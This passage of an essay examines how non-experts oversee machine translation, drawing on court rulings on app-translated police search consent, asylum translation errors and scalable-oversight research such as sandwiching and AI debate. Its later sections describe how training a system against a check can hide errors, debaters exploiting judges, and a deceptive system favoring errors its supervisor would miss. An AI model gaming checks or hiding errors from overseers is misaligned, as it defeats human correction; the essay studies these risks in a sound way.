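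The researchers attribute the contrast to different cultural attitudes towards automated translation. The Chinese students did expect ChatGPT to revise better than they could, while the Spanish students expected it to do worse. But the groups also differed in country and level of study, and they judged different translations. Both groups could read the English, so their answers show how far trainee translators trust an AI reviser. They don't show how far people caught in an earthquake would trust the instructions, and the study didn't measure what anyone would do.

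Some of the errors had disappeared by April 2025. ChatGPT then produced "door frame" without special prompting, but the trouble with "drop" remained. Ayvazyan and colleagues would focus mainly on rewriting the English, for example by telling people to crawl under a table. They also want a person to check and take responsibility for the final text. Most of the students agreed that AI could help if a person checked its work.

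### Testing a translator with known answers

In January 2025, large numbers of Americans who feared a ban on TikTok joined Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. Within days, the platform launched a translation feature based on language models. Its bilingual announcement said in Chinese that the feature had arrived, but in English that "Translation is coming". *Machine Translation in the Wild* (He, 2026) analysed 6,723 comments on 11 official posts promoting the feature. Of the 3,045 comments classified as giving an opinion, 78% were positive.

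Many users tested the feature in their comments. Most often they tried ordinary language, usually just a greeting, a single word or a name such as KFC. Others posted Morse code, Braille, internet abbreviations or strings of numbers. The feature delighted people with successes such as turning "73 76 79 86 69 89 79 85" into "I LOVE YOU", which is correct in ASCII, a standard code that gives each letter a number.

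A strength of these tests is that the users knew the right answer and could mark the result. But decoding numbers is a different task from translating. In ASCII, 73 always stands for a capital I, whereas a translator has to work out from the rest of the sentence whether the English word "hold" means keep or stop. If one system mistranslates 1% of medical instructions and another mistranslates 10%, but both decode ASCII perfectly, watching a system decode even a hundred messages won't help someone tell which of the two they have.

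He warns that users may then accept ordinary translations uncritically, but the comments don't show whether they did. One of the official posts had a row of symbols as its title and asked readers to translate it, which probably encouraged the codes. Most of the complaints were about practical matters, such as being unable to find the translation button.

A better test would use the kind of text the person needs to translate. Someone who reads only Chinese could take a health leaflet published in English and Chinese, put the English through the app and compare the result with the printed Chinese. But this tests only translation into Chinese, so they would still not know how good the app's English is when they write to a doctor.

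## Court rulings and asylum cases

Interpreters may review a machine-translated conversation when it becomes evidence, long after the people involved have acted on it. In several American cases, an officer who spoke little or no Spanish used a translation app to talk to a driver during a traffic stop, then asked to search the car. A judge later had to decide what the driver had understood.

### A traffic stop in Kansas

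At about three in the morning on 21 September 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora on a Kansas highway because his car's registration was suspended. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English. In the patrol car, Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen and answered in Spanish or broken English. The stop led to *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas.

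Wolting learned that Cruz-Zamora was carrying $7,700 in cash. He testified that he then typed "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed two fingers at his own eyes and then at the car. By his account, Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah go" and told him not to steal the money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. American police may search a car without a warrant if the driver consents, but the prosecution must prove consent. Cruz-Zamora asked the court to exclude the drugs, saying he hadn't understood that Wolting was asking for permission.

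Google Translate rendered "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", and translated that back as "Can I find the car". The Spanish verb *buscar* means to look for something. *"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that the English word "search" can mean either to look for something or to look through it.

Two professional interpreters testified. Johana Garcia, who had translated the recording of the stop, said a Spanish speaker wouldn't ask to search a car in quite this way. Sara Gardner said the Spanish was literally correct but was not the question Wolting meant to ask. She counted nine times when the driver said he didn't understand. At one point he asked, "Do you have a driver for the license?", apparently repeating a garbled question about his driving licence. Wolting had rephrased a few questions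 but thought the answers generally fitted what he asked.

### Why consent and good faith both failed

The patrol car's camera recorded the driver's voice, but nobody kept the typed questions or their translations, so the court couldn't be sure what the driver had agreed to. Shortly before he said yes, he said he was going to look for something in front of the car, then told Wolting he didn't understand. Wolting typed again, and the driver answered, "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." His remark about looking for something would fit the ordinary sense of *buscar*, "to look for", though the court did not conclude that he had understood it that way.

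The court ruled that the prosecution had not shown consent that was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". This is weaker than a finding that the translation misled the driver. Wolting's testimony included a remark about the driver's money, which suggests that the driver did understand, because a man who thought the trooper was looking for a car would have had little reason to worry about his money. The court recorded the remark but didn't discuss it when deciding on consent.

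Courts can admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer reasonably relied on somebody else's mistake. The prosecution also argued that this applied here, because the mistake was Google's and an officer who speaks no Spanish can't check a live interpreter's translation either. The court answered that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when better options exist. Wolting had agreed that a live interpreter would be more reliable, though he also testified that he hadn't known one was available to him.

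This reasoning is close to the threshold rule. The app may be equally likely to mistranslate a question about a destination and a request to search, but mistranslating the request does more harm. The prosecution was right that Wolting couldn't have checked an interpreter's Spanish, but an interpreter would probably have made fewer mistakes, and could have noticed that the driver was confused and explained the question.

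The Volokh Conspiracy post reaches the same result by comparing Google Translate with a police database of arrest warrants. It argues that officers can reasonably trust the database because it is usually accurate and exists for that purpose, whereas everyone knows that Google Translate gives only a rough idea of the meaning. That argument was stronger in 2018 than it is now. The court also relied on testimony that the software translated literally and could not use context, which is not true of current language models.

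### Similar requests, different rulings

A Texas court had accepted the same verb a year earlier, in *United States v. Salas Antuna*. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way to Obtain Search Consents* (Grosdidier, 2019) describes the stop. The trooper first asked in English, "Can I look? Can I search?", pointing to his eyes and then to the boot, and Salas Antuna opened it. The trooper found nothing, so he used Google Translate to ask "¿Puedo buscar?" twice. Salas Antuna said yes both times, and the trooper found methamphetamine. The court held that the words were clear enough in context, and that the trooper had in any case relied on the translation in good faith.

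The Kansas court distinguished the Texas case mainly because Salas Antuna had opened the boot when asked in English. Opening a boot is better evidence of understanding than saying yes. But he did this before the trooper used the app, so it doesn't show that the translation worked. The earlier search may only have made it easier for him to guess what the translation meant.

U.S. appeals courts have ruled on similar wording that officers produced without an app. In *United States v. Leiva* (2016), the Seventh Circuit upheld consent given after a trooper asked, "Puedo buscar su coche?" In *United States v. Martinez* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit upheld consent given to an officer who used *registrar*, which can mean either "search" or "register". He had learned the phrase in police training, although he used Google Translate for other questions. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District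 of Pennsylvania, in *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), and the Sixth Circuit, in *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (2025), considered requests made through Google Translate.

| Case | Verb used for "search" | Driver's response | Ruling on consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiva, 2016 | *Buscar*, the trooper's own Spanish | "Yes", a nod and "Sí" | Valid |
| Salas Antuna, 2017 | *Buscar*, from Google Translate | Opened the boot, later said "sí" twice | Valid |
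| Cruz-Zamora, 2018 | Probably *buscar*, from Google Translate | "Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes" | Not proved, drugs excluded |
| Ramirez-Mendoza, 2021 | *Registrar*, from Google Translate | "Uh-huh" and a nod | Not proved, drugs admitted on other grounds |
| Martinez, 2024 | *Registrar*, from police training | A nod, "yeah" and "no problemo" | Valid |
| Ceja-Torres, 2025 | Not quoted, from Google Translate | A nod | Valid |

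People who knew both languages disagreed about the right verb. In Leiva's case, three defence experts said that *buscar* was wrong and that the trooper should have used *registrar* or *revisar*. In Martinez's case, the defence experts objected to *registrar*. One of them, a court interpreter, reported a colleague's view that nobody in Cuba, where Martinez came from, would take it to mean "search". But the Drug Enforcement Administration uses *registrar* in its Spanish consent form, and the interpreter admitted that in context he had no doubt what the officer was asking. Google Translate turned the officer's phrase back into "allow vehicle registration?" An officer who checked the translation this way would have rejected wording much like that on an official form, and the experts would still have disagreed about whether the wording was wrong.

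### Being right in general and right this time

The Pennsylvania court explained most fully why an app's general usefulness isn't enough. Corporal Mark Conrad spoke into his phone, which displayed and read out the Spanish, and Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza answered the same way. They managed to discuss her journey, but the app produced some strange translations. It translated her as saying that her boyfriend "is a trailer" (he drove a lorry) and that she planned to "mark" him, when according to a government linguist she had said she would call him.

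Conrad then said that he "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" The linguist's translation suggests that this came out in Spanish as a statement that he liked to search the car. Ramirez-Mendoza testified that she thought he was talking about checking cars and didn't realise he meant to look inside hers.

The judge found that she had not understood. He would not rely on the linguist's translation because the prosecution hadn't called the linguist to explain it, and he noted that nobody had offered proof that *registrar* means "search". Even if the linguist was right, he wrote, a statement puts more pressure on a driver than a request does. Of the app's general record, he wrote, "It need only fail once to obviate a suspect's consent." Conrad needed what Lee and See call resolution, a way to tell whether this particular translation was good. He had seen several bad ones and carried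 on without checking. His department had written consent forms, and he had a trained drug dog in his car.

Despite the ruling, the court let the prosecution use the fentanyl Conrad had found. Ramirez-Mendoza had shown him false identification, and this and other suspicious details gave him legal grounds to search without her consent.

The Sixth Circuit, by contrast, accepted that Javier Ceja-Torres had understood a Kentucky trooper's translated request to search the car. Trooper Ethan Whitlock typed questions into a translation app, showed Ceja-Torres the Spanish and got answers in English. When he asked to search the car, Ceja-Torres nodded. Whitlock testified that Spanish speakers had understood the app on other occasions, and that their confusion was obvious when they didn't. The court reasoned that Ceja-Torres had shown no such confusion.

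Whitlock's experience is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he could only learn about the misunderstandings that showed. A driver who misunderstood a question but answered calmly, as the nanny did when asked about the cashew allergy, would have seemed to understand.

Ceja-Torres's lawyers gave examples in which Google Translate had turned "search" into the Spanish for "register". The court replied that he would have looked puzzled if Whitlock had asked to register his vehicle. But one reason for the stop was that a frame partly covered the registration sticker on his number plate, so a question about registration might not have seemed so strange to him.

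The two courts also treated missing evidence differently. The court in Kansas held the lack of a record of the Spanish against the prosecution, while the Sixth Circuit held the lack of evidence of a mistranslation against the driver. This is partly because the Sixth Circuit was hearing an appeal, so it didn't decide for itself whether the translation was accurate and would overturn the trial court's findings of fact only if they were clearly wrong.

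A better record of the conversation would leave less to dispute. The Pennsylvania court describes *United States v. Mendez-Bernal* (2020), in which a Georgia court accepted consent given through a phone app. The Georgia court had a certified translation of the conversation, which indicated that the driver had agreed.

### A witness letter translated by ChatGPT

In a British asylum case, the judge read a witness letter that ChatGPT had translated from Arabic into English. *AA v SOSHD*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), reports the decision, which the First-tier Tribunal's immigration and asylum chamber gave on 5 October 2026. The appellant said he had been politically active in Egypt. The letter, from a supporting witness known as YR, described him as a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood.

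At the hearing, YR first said he had written the letter with somebody's help and his daughter had translated it into English. The judge then noticed an offer near the end of the letter to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format" or to use "more neutral wording", which was evidently a chatbot's message to its user. When asked about it, YR said he had written the letter in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

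The judge called it unfortunate that the tribunal had to spot this because the appellant's solicitors, who filed the letter, had not. He also criticised the lack of a proper witness statement with a signed declaration that its contents were true. Mr Lack, evidently the Home Office's representative, did not argue that the use of ChatGPT should reduce the letter's weight, given that a person had also been involved. He objected that YR's evidence went further than what the appellant had said about himself. The tribunal therefore had no dispute to settle about how much weight to give a ChatGPT translation.

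Nothing in Lee's account suggests that the translation was wrong. But if a witness seems to exaggerate, the exaggeration could come from the witness or from the software, and the only way to tell is to read the Arabic. The daughter's comparison was a real check, although she was not independent and nobody reports how well she knows either language.

Lee concludes that anyone filing documents should look for stray AI text. British immigration lawyers have a wider and stricter duty. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), a decision about invented case citations, the Upper Tribunal held that lawyers must make sure their arguments are factually and legally accurate. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* quotes the tribunal as saying that it makes no difference whether a trainee or ChatGPT inserted the error, because the lawyer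 in charge must make sure somebody checks the documents.

A solicitor who cannot read Arabic needs somebody who reads both languages to vouch for a translation from it. Looking up citations and checking the English for a chatbot's leftover offer of help will not reveal a mistranslated verb. In another asylum appeal that reached the Upper Tribunal, a judge had noted that the appellant's documents came without a translator's statement that the translation was accurate.

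### The Afghan claim in which "I" became "we"

The most widely repeated American case comes from journalists and advocates. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking woman whose asylum claim a court had rejected. She had said in interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the volunteer and advocacy network Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

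Other accounts differ. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an unnamed translator describes what is apparently the same case but says the language was Dari. Rest of World dates Mirkhail's discovery to 2020, while Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* mentions a rejected Afghan claim "in the past year". These may be different cases, or people may have misremembered one. None of these reports quotes the judge's decision, so it is unclear how much the pronoun contributed to the rejection.

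The "40%" figure that often accompanies this story is one translator's estimate. It has appeared in two forms, and nobody has published a count to support either. Muhammed Yaseen, of the network's Afghan team, told Rest of World that he would expect at least 40% of decisions on refugees' applications to be incorrect if people relied on machines. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation report, The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, the network's founder, Ariel Koren, said a translator had estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. This second version is one person's recollection of his own caseload, and a problem with a case need not mean a wrong decision.

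Yaseen's examples are more useful than his percentage. He said the tools he had tested couldn't translate some Dari words for relatives or some military ranks. For a former soldier who fought alongside American forces, his rank may be central to his claim that the Taliban would persecute him.

The Star also reports the case of "Carlos", a Brazilian who spent six months in immigration detention. He couldn't read, so he dictated his asylum papers in Portuguese to a translation app on a tablet, and couldn't check even whether it had transcribed his words correctly. Samara Zuza, a translator who later worked with him, found wrong place names and reversed sentences in the form that went to the court. She believes his first attempts to win release failed because of these errors, though the report gives no official reason.

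These stories come from people who work for organisations that provide human translation, and many of them oppose machine translation in asylum work. But they are also among the few who can read both the original and the translation. Nobody outside the government seems to know how often officials rely on the software, and the immigration agency and the Justice Department did not answer the foundation's questions. Browning (2026) warns in a law review article that immigration lawyers can also introduce errors, by putting faulty translations into their own clients' claims when they don't check their AI tools.

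### How a translation error can look like a lie

An asylum judge often has little evidence besides the applicant's own account, and compares one version of it with another. If an applicant uses "I" in her interview but the machine translation of her Pashto statement has "we", the judge sees two clear English sentences that contradict each other. Nothing in the wording suggests a machine error. The applicant may not be able to read the English statement, and her lawyer may not be able to read the Pashto. If the judge asks who was with her, she may not know why, and her puzzled answer may sound evasive.

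Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that 100 truthful and 100 untruthful applicants apply. Without translation errors, 10 of the truthful ones and 40 of the untruthful ones contradict themselves. A judge who finds a contradiction is then looking at an untruthful applicant 80% of the time. Now suppose that the software independently adds a contradiction to 30% of all statements. If $a$ is the share of applicants who would contradict themselves anyway and $t$ is the share of statements to which the software adds a contradiction, the share with at least one is

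$$1 - (1-a)(1-t).$$

With translation errors included, 37% of the truthful applicants and 58% of the untruthful ones have a contradiction on record. Only 61% of the applicants with a contradiction are therefore untruthful. A judge who doesn't know about the translation errors will give contradictions too much weight, and one who rejects every applicant with a contradiction will turn away 37 truthful people instead of 10.

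Before relying on a contradiction in translated evidence, the judge could ask an independent translator to read the original passage. Checking one pronoun takes far less time than retranslating the file. But this works only if somebody has kept the original, and it won't catch a translation error that makes two conflicting accounts agree.

### Why these cases give no error rate

In all six searches, the police found evidence of a crime. A driver who misunderstood the question but had nothing illegal in the car would usually have driven away, and no court would have heard about it. Nobody asks a court to examine an accurate translation that caused no dispute either, and an applicant whose asylum claim succeeds has no reason to look for errors in its translation.

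Court reports can't show how often the software is wrong. If officers made 10,000 requests through an app that mistranslated 10% of them, there would be 1,000 bad requests, the same number as if they made 100,000 through an app that mistranslated 1%. If the same share of bad requests ended up in court, both apps would produce the same number of disputed cases, even though one makes errors ten times as often. Nobody has published the number of requests or the share that reach a court. In 2021, the Pennsylvania court knew of only a handful of rulings on app-translated consent.

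The number of disputed cases could mislead in either direction. These cases are more likely than ordinary ones to involve a bad translation, which makes the software look worse than it is. Defendants also have a strong reason to say they didn't understand, whether or not they did. But many bad translations never come to light, so the small number of cases doesn't show that they are rare.

The rulings also don't show which translations were good, because each court was deciding whether a driver had agreed to a search, and a driver can understand a bad translation with the help of a gesture. Courts upheld consent in four of the six cases, including two in which the officer had used *buscar*.

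To find the actual rate, police would have to save the original and the translation of every exchange, and bilingual reviewers would have to check a random sample. That sample would have to include stops in which the officer found nothing.

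## What this shows about oversight by non-experts

A court that doubts a translation can call someone who reads both languages, but people who supervise AI on other work may have nobody to call, because the work is too difficult for them and perhaps for anyone they could hire. AI researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform the supervisor on most of the skills a task needs. The problem also affects training, because developers shape language models partly by having people rate their answers, and a rater who can't tell a good answer from a bad one that sounds plausible will reward both.

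### Translation as a test case

Testing a method of oversight requires someone who knows the right answers. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed doing this through sandwiching. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group supervises the model with whatever aids the researchers want to test, but without help from the experts, who only grade the result. If the non-experts can match the experts, the method might also work on tasks for which there are no experts.

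Translation was one of Cotra's three examples. Developers would train a model to translate between English and French using feedback from fluent bilinguals. They would then try to match its performance using feedback only from people who are fluent in one of the languages and "barely know the other", or have only a dictionary.

The translation experiments have this structure. In Mehandru and colleagues' study, 65 physicians who knew no Chinese supervised Google Translate, and three bilingual physicians supplied the right answers. The 65 knew medicine and knew what each message was meant to say, so Chinese was the only skill they lacked. But they only had to accept or reject finished translations, which is a smaller job than Cotra had in mind. Non-experts who train a model also have to repeatedly pick the better of two passable translations, and the model learns any mistake they make consistently.

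A sandwiching experiment also needs experts who are clearly better than the model. In the Seattle audit, professionals were far better than the software in Somali, but in Spanish they made errors as often as the software did, so one professional's Spanish translation was no better a standard than the machine's.

Some commenters on Cotra's post doubted that non-experts could succeed. One compared them to a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but not the law, and who hires a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The commenter argued that people have had this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. Another expected models trained on non-experts' feedback to produce work that looks good without being good. Cotra agreed that this was a major danger and that the experts must have no part in the training, because otherwise their knowledge could explain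 a success.

### Experiments outside translation

Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind. They hired ten people, five for each of two multiple-choice tests, and let them question a language model in a chat window. One test used exam questions, many of them specialised. The other asked about a 5,000-word story and allowed five minutes to answer.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
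|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model beat both the model and their own unaided scores, but the study's conditions favored this result. Participants learned the right answer after each question, which no real supervisor would, although their accuracy hardly rose over the session. The researchers also left out one person from each group for doing too well unaided. Access to the model raised average confidence on the exam questions by 26 percentage points, from 54% to 80%, but raised accuracy by only 18 points. When the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, only 81% of the answers were right.

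Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these results in *Confirmation bias* and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse on the exam questions. They suspect that much of the gain came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy combines what the person and the model each know, so it can beat either alone without anybody judging the model's reasoning. It stops working once the model knows everything the person knows, and a doctor who reads no Somali has no knowledge of the language to add.

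In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question an older ChatGPT model, which had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. They correctly answered 72 questions that the model had got wrong, but missed about 100 that it had got right.

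Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the other half when the model was wrong, though not reliably better overall. Of the 72 successes, 20 came in chats where the model switched to the right answer itself. In another 40, participants noticed the model contradict itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose wrong replies are consistent with each other.

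In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. Some questions asked which of two Lojban translations of an English sentence was better. The two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" differed in a single word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also saw a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

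Across all four subjects, people with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%. Ten others who worked without any AI also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think people may have counted any confirmed detail as support for the whole answer. Someone who confirmed the Lojban for "funeral" might also feel surer about "cry".

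Debate is a more ambitious method, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested it with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. In a comparison group, it played a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

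| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain for single judges was probably smaller than it looks. They started below 50%, so they would have improved on average by guessing again at random, and their final score isn't reliably better than a coin flip (the percentages imply 92 judges). But the people who read debates before a group discussion started near 50% and also improved, so debate probably did help. Discussing the debate afterwards didn't improve accuracy further. The weighted votes combine answers these judges had already given, so they aren't a separate experiment. Confidence was somewhat informative here, since answers given with at least 75 out of 100 confidence were right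 74% of the time, compared with 61% of all answers.

AI judges benefited less consistently. With no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), however, reports that language models that took on the profiles and beliefs of particular people judged 78.5% of claims about COVID-19 correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

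Unlike the adviser in the debate experiment, a translation app is usually right. Someone who is right 65% of the time when weighing arguments would be right more often if they accepted every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method that had beaten consulting a leading model alone when the judges were human and the model chose which answer to defend.

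### Substitutes for competence

People who can't judge the work themselves have to rely on something else.

| Substitute | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A second system checks the work | It catches the errors that the first system makes | Both systems accept the same error, or the user misreads the warning |
| The user asks questions about the content | The user knows what the answers should be, and they reflect the actual output | The system gives the right answer about a wrong translation, or nobody asks about the faulty part |
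| Experts audit a sample | The sample is large enough and resembles later work | The software changes, or the sample misses a rare but serious error |
| Users learn from outcomes | Failures become visible, and people can trace them to the output | Nobody reports the harm, or it comes before the lesson |
| Rules limit what the system may do | People can sort tasks by risk beforehand | A routine task turns out to be dangerous, or people break the rule because they have no alternative |

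Only the first two can flag a particular bad translation before someone acts on it, and both require some work from the user. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as the verifier of a claim and distinguishes how often the check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check wrongly. The quality labels shown to physicians failed in both ways. The software gave its best label to two risky translations, and many physicians handed over others despite a worse label.

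If $a$ is the first rate and $b$ the second, a false claim gets through at most $a + b$ of the time. With rates of 10% and 15%, the limit is 25%. Cutting the software's rate tenfold, to 1%, lowers the limit only to 16%, because the person still makes the same mistakes.

Questions work best when the user can verify the answers. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study asked the model to quote the sentence that supported its answer, then looked for it in the story. A doctor can ask which Somali word means "stop", but needs a dictionary or a Somali speaker to confirm the reply.

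Expert audits are more dependable but need large samples. Suppose that bilingual reviewers check $n$ randomly chosen translations and find no harmful errors. They can be 95% confident that the error rate is below $p$ if

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05.$$

Showing that the rate of harmful errors is below 2% takes 149 translations without one. If an error would be harmful enough to require a rate below 0.02%, it takes about 15,000. Each language needs its own sample, and a software update can make the result obsolete. Even a good audit can only show whether to use the system for the kind of text tested, not which future translations will be wrong.

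Feedback from outcomes costs less, but in Han and colleagues' game, players with little French learned mainly to ask for more help.

Limits on what machine translation may be used for require the least language knowledge from the user. An officer who knows no Spanish can still follow the Kansas court's distinction between asking for a destination and asking for consent to a search.

### Why a check must fail independently

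A check is useful only if it tends to work when the system fails. Backtranslation by the same app may miss a mistake, because whatever caused the mistake can also hide it.

Adding a second check runs into the same problem. Suppose that each of two checks misses a share $m$ of bad translations, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

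If two checks each miss 20 of 100 bad translations and their misses are unrelated, only 4 get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12 get through. With a correlation of 1, all 20 do, so the second check reassures the user without catching any more bad translations.

In Carro and colleagues' study, panels of AI judges gained more from discussion when they combined different models. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that drew on several models. When all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 51% to 48%, a change that could be due to chance. Among the copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (16.5%) than they corrected a wrong one (8.6%). Enlarging the panel from three copies to seven brought no reliable improvement.

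Buying the second system from another company doesn't guarantee independence, because both companies may have trained on much the same text. A hospital could test for independence by collecting errors that bilingual staff had found in the first system's output and counting how many the second system flags. Errors that researchers plant won't work for this test, because the first system didn't make them.

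Carpuat and colleagues cite studies in which readers understood more when they saw translations from two systems. A reader can spot where two English versions disagree and be careful about that part. A sender who can't read Somali would see that the words in two Somali versions differ, but not whether the difference matters.

### Training a system to pass the check

Developers can also ruin a good check by training the system to pass it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 translations are bad and a check catches 80 of them, so 20 reach patients. The developer then trains the software until the check raises no warnings. Training can remove a warning either by correcting the error or by replacing it with one the check doesn't recognise. If it does each 40 times, the software produces 60 bad translations instead of 100, but all 60 pass the check and reach patients, three times as many as before.

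If the training had corrected all 80 errors, 20 bad translations would still pass the check. The pass rate would be perfect in both cases, so only somebody who reads the language could tell the developer which had happened.

Cotra gives the example of a 2020 project in which researchers trained a model to write summaries that people would rate highly. They used a second model to predict the ratings. When they pushed the first model too hard to get high predicted ratings, its summaries became repetitive and sometimes offensive. The researchers dealt with this by penalising summaries that strayed too far from what people write.

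A human judge can also be the weak check. Recchia and colleagues describe an earlier debate study in which a single adviser was wrong half the time. Judges agreed with the adviser more often when it was a stronger model, so their accuracy fell. Studies of training with debate have had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which this training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and another in which it reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method.

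A developer can keep a check useful by leaving it out of training. Bilingual reviewers who grade a fresh sample every month can find errors that the automatic check no longer catches, provided the developer doesn't train on their grades and test on the same sentences. Cotra wanted the experts kept out of the training for the same reason.

### A rule that requires human review

American health regulations take some of these decisions away from the user. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and the regulations under it cover people with limited English. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

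- The text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The rule doesn't ban machine translation or set an acceptable error rate. A discharge sheet with drug doses meets all three conditions, while directions to the car park probably meet none. Each condition depends on the text's purpose or its original wording, so a doctor can apply all three without reading the translation. A reassuring backtranslation doesn't remove the need for review.

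The clause sets no deadline. *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's summary of a letter from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), says the review must take place "as soon as practicable", which could be after the patient has gone home. The letter also says that a hospital can't meet the translation requirements just by relying on an employee who claims to be proficient.

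Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that HHS reviewed the research before proposing the rule and concluded that every study showed error rates too high for actual use. That research predates current language models. It still describes the Somali results from Seattle fairly well, but not the Spanish ones, and the rule treats both languages alike.

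The review clause was still in the eCFR in late July 2026, but the federal government has become less supportive of language access in general. NILC's *Trump Administration's Attempts to Dismantle Language Access* (2025), a commentary by an immigrants' rights group, argued in response to new Justice Department guidance that civil rights law still applied. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), published in October, describes a new rule under which HHS will no longer treat a policy as discriminatory under Title VI, an older civil rights law, merely because it harms one group more than others. An explainer from the National Health Law Program (2024) had listed unintentional discrimination against people with limited English as unlawful under both Title VI and Section 1557. The review clause imposes a specific duty and doesn't mention unequal effects,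 so a hospital can't assume that the new rule cancels it, though enforcement may be less certain.

The main practical objection is that there are too few reviewers. Professional translators are already hard to get, as Khoong's figure for outpatient settings and the delays in Seattle suggest. If nobody can review a Somali sheet in time, a hospital that follows the rule strictly may send the patient home with an English one. Reviewers are probably scarcest for less common languages, where the software also tends to be worst and review is most needed.

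Reviewing took less than half as long as translating in Brewster and colleagues' study, so the same staff could cover more than twice as many sheets. Hospitals could also share reviewers by video or phone. But because the rule doesn't distinguish between languages, reviewers also spend time on Spanish sheets that the software may translate as well as a professional would.

### Where the analogy breaks down

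Translation software doesn't try to hide its mistakes. When a Google Translate error instructed a patient to keep taking a medicine, the software had not selected that error to get past the doctor. A system trying to mislead its supervisor would favor errors the supervisor would miss. A method that fails to catch accidental errors is therefore unlikely to catch deliberate ones, but a method that works for translation may still fail against a system that is trying to deceive. For example, comparing the numbers in two texts catches a wrong dose only because the software doesn't try to conceal it. Training a system against a check can make its accidental errors more like deliberate ones, because the errors that remain may be those the check misses, even if the system doesn't intend to hide them.

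Translation also has experts, so a hospital that wonders whether its doctors are accepting bad translations can pay two bilingual reviewers to find out. Where nobody can judge the work, nobody can run such an audit or grade a sandwiching experiment. Cotra saw no particular reason why methods that had worked across many subjects and levels of ability should stop working once models became slightly better than the best people, but that argument may not extend to much stronger models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research that compared oversight methods in four games. Debate did best when the gap in ability was held constant, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

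Most of the translations in these experiments were single sentences, and an error such as a wrong dose is wrong regardless of the surrounding text. However, a long program can fail because two parts that each look correct don't work together, and a research report can depend on one bad assumption near the beginning. Splitting such work into small pieces, as Cotra suggests, helps only if each fault lies within a single piece.

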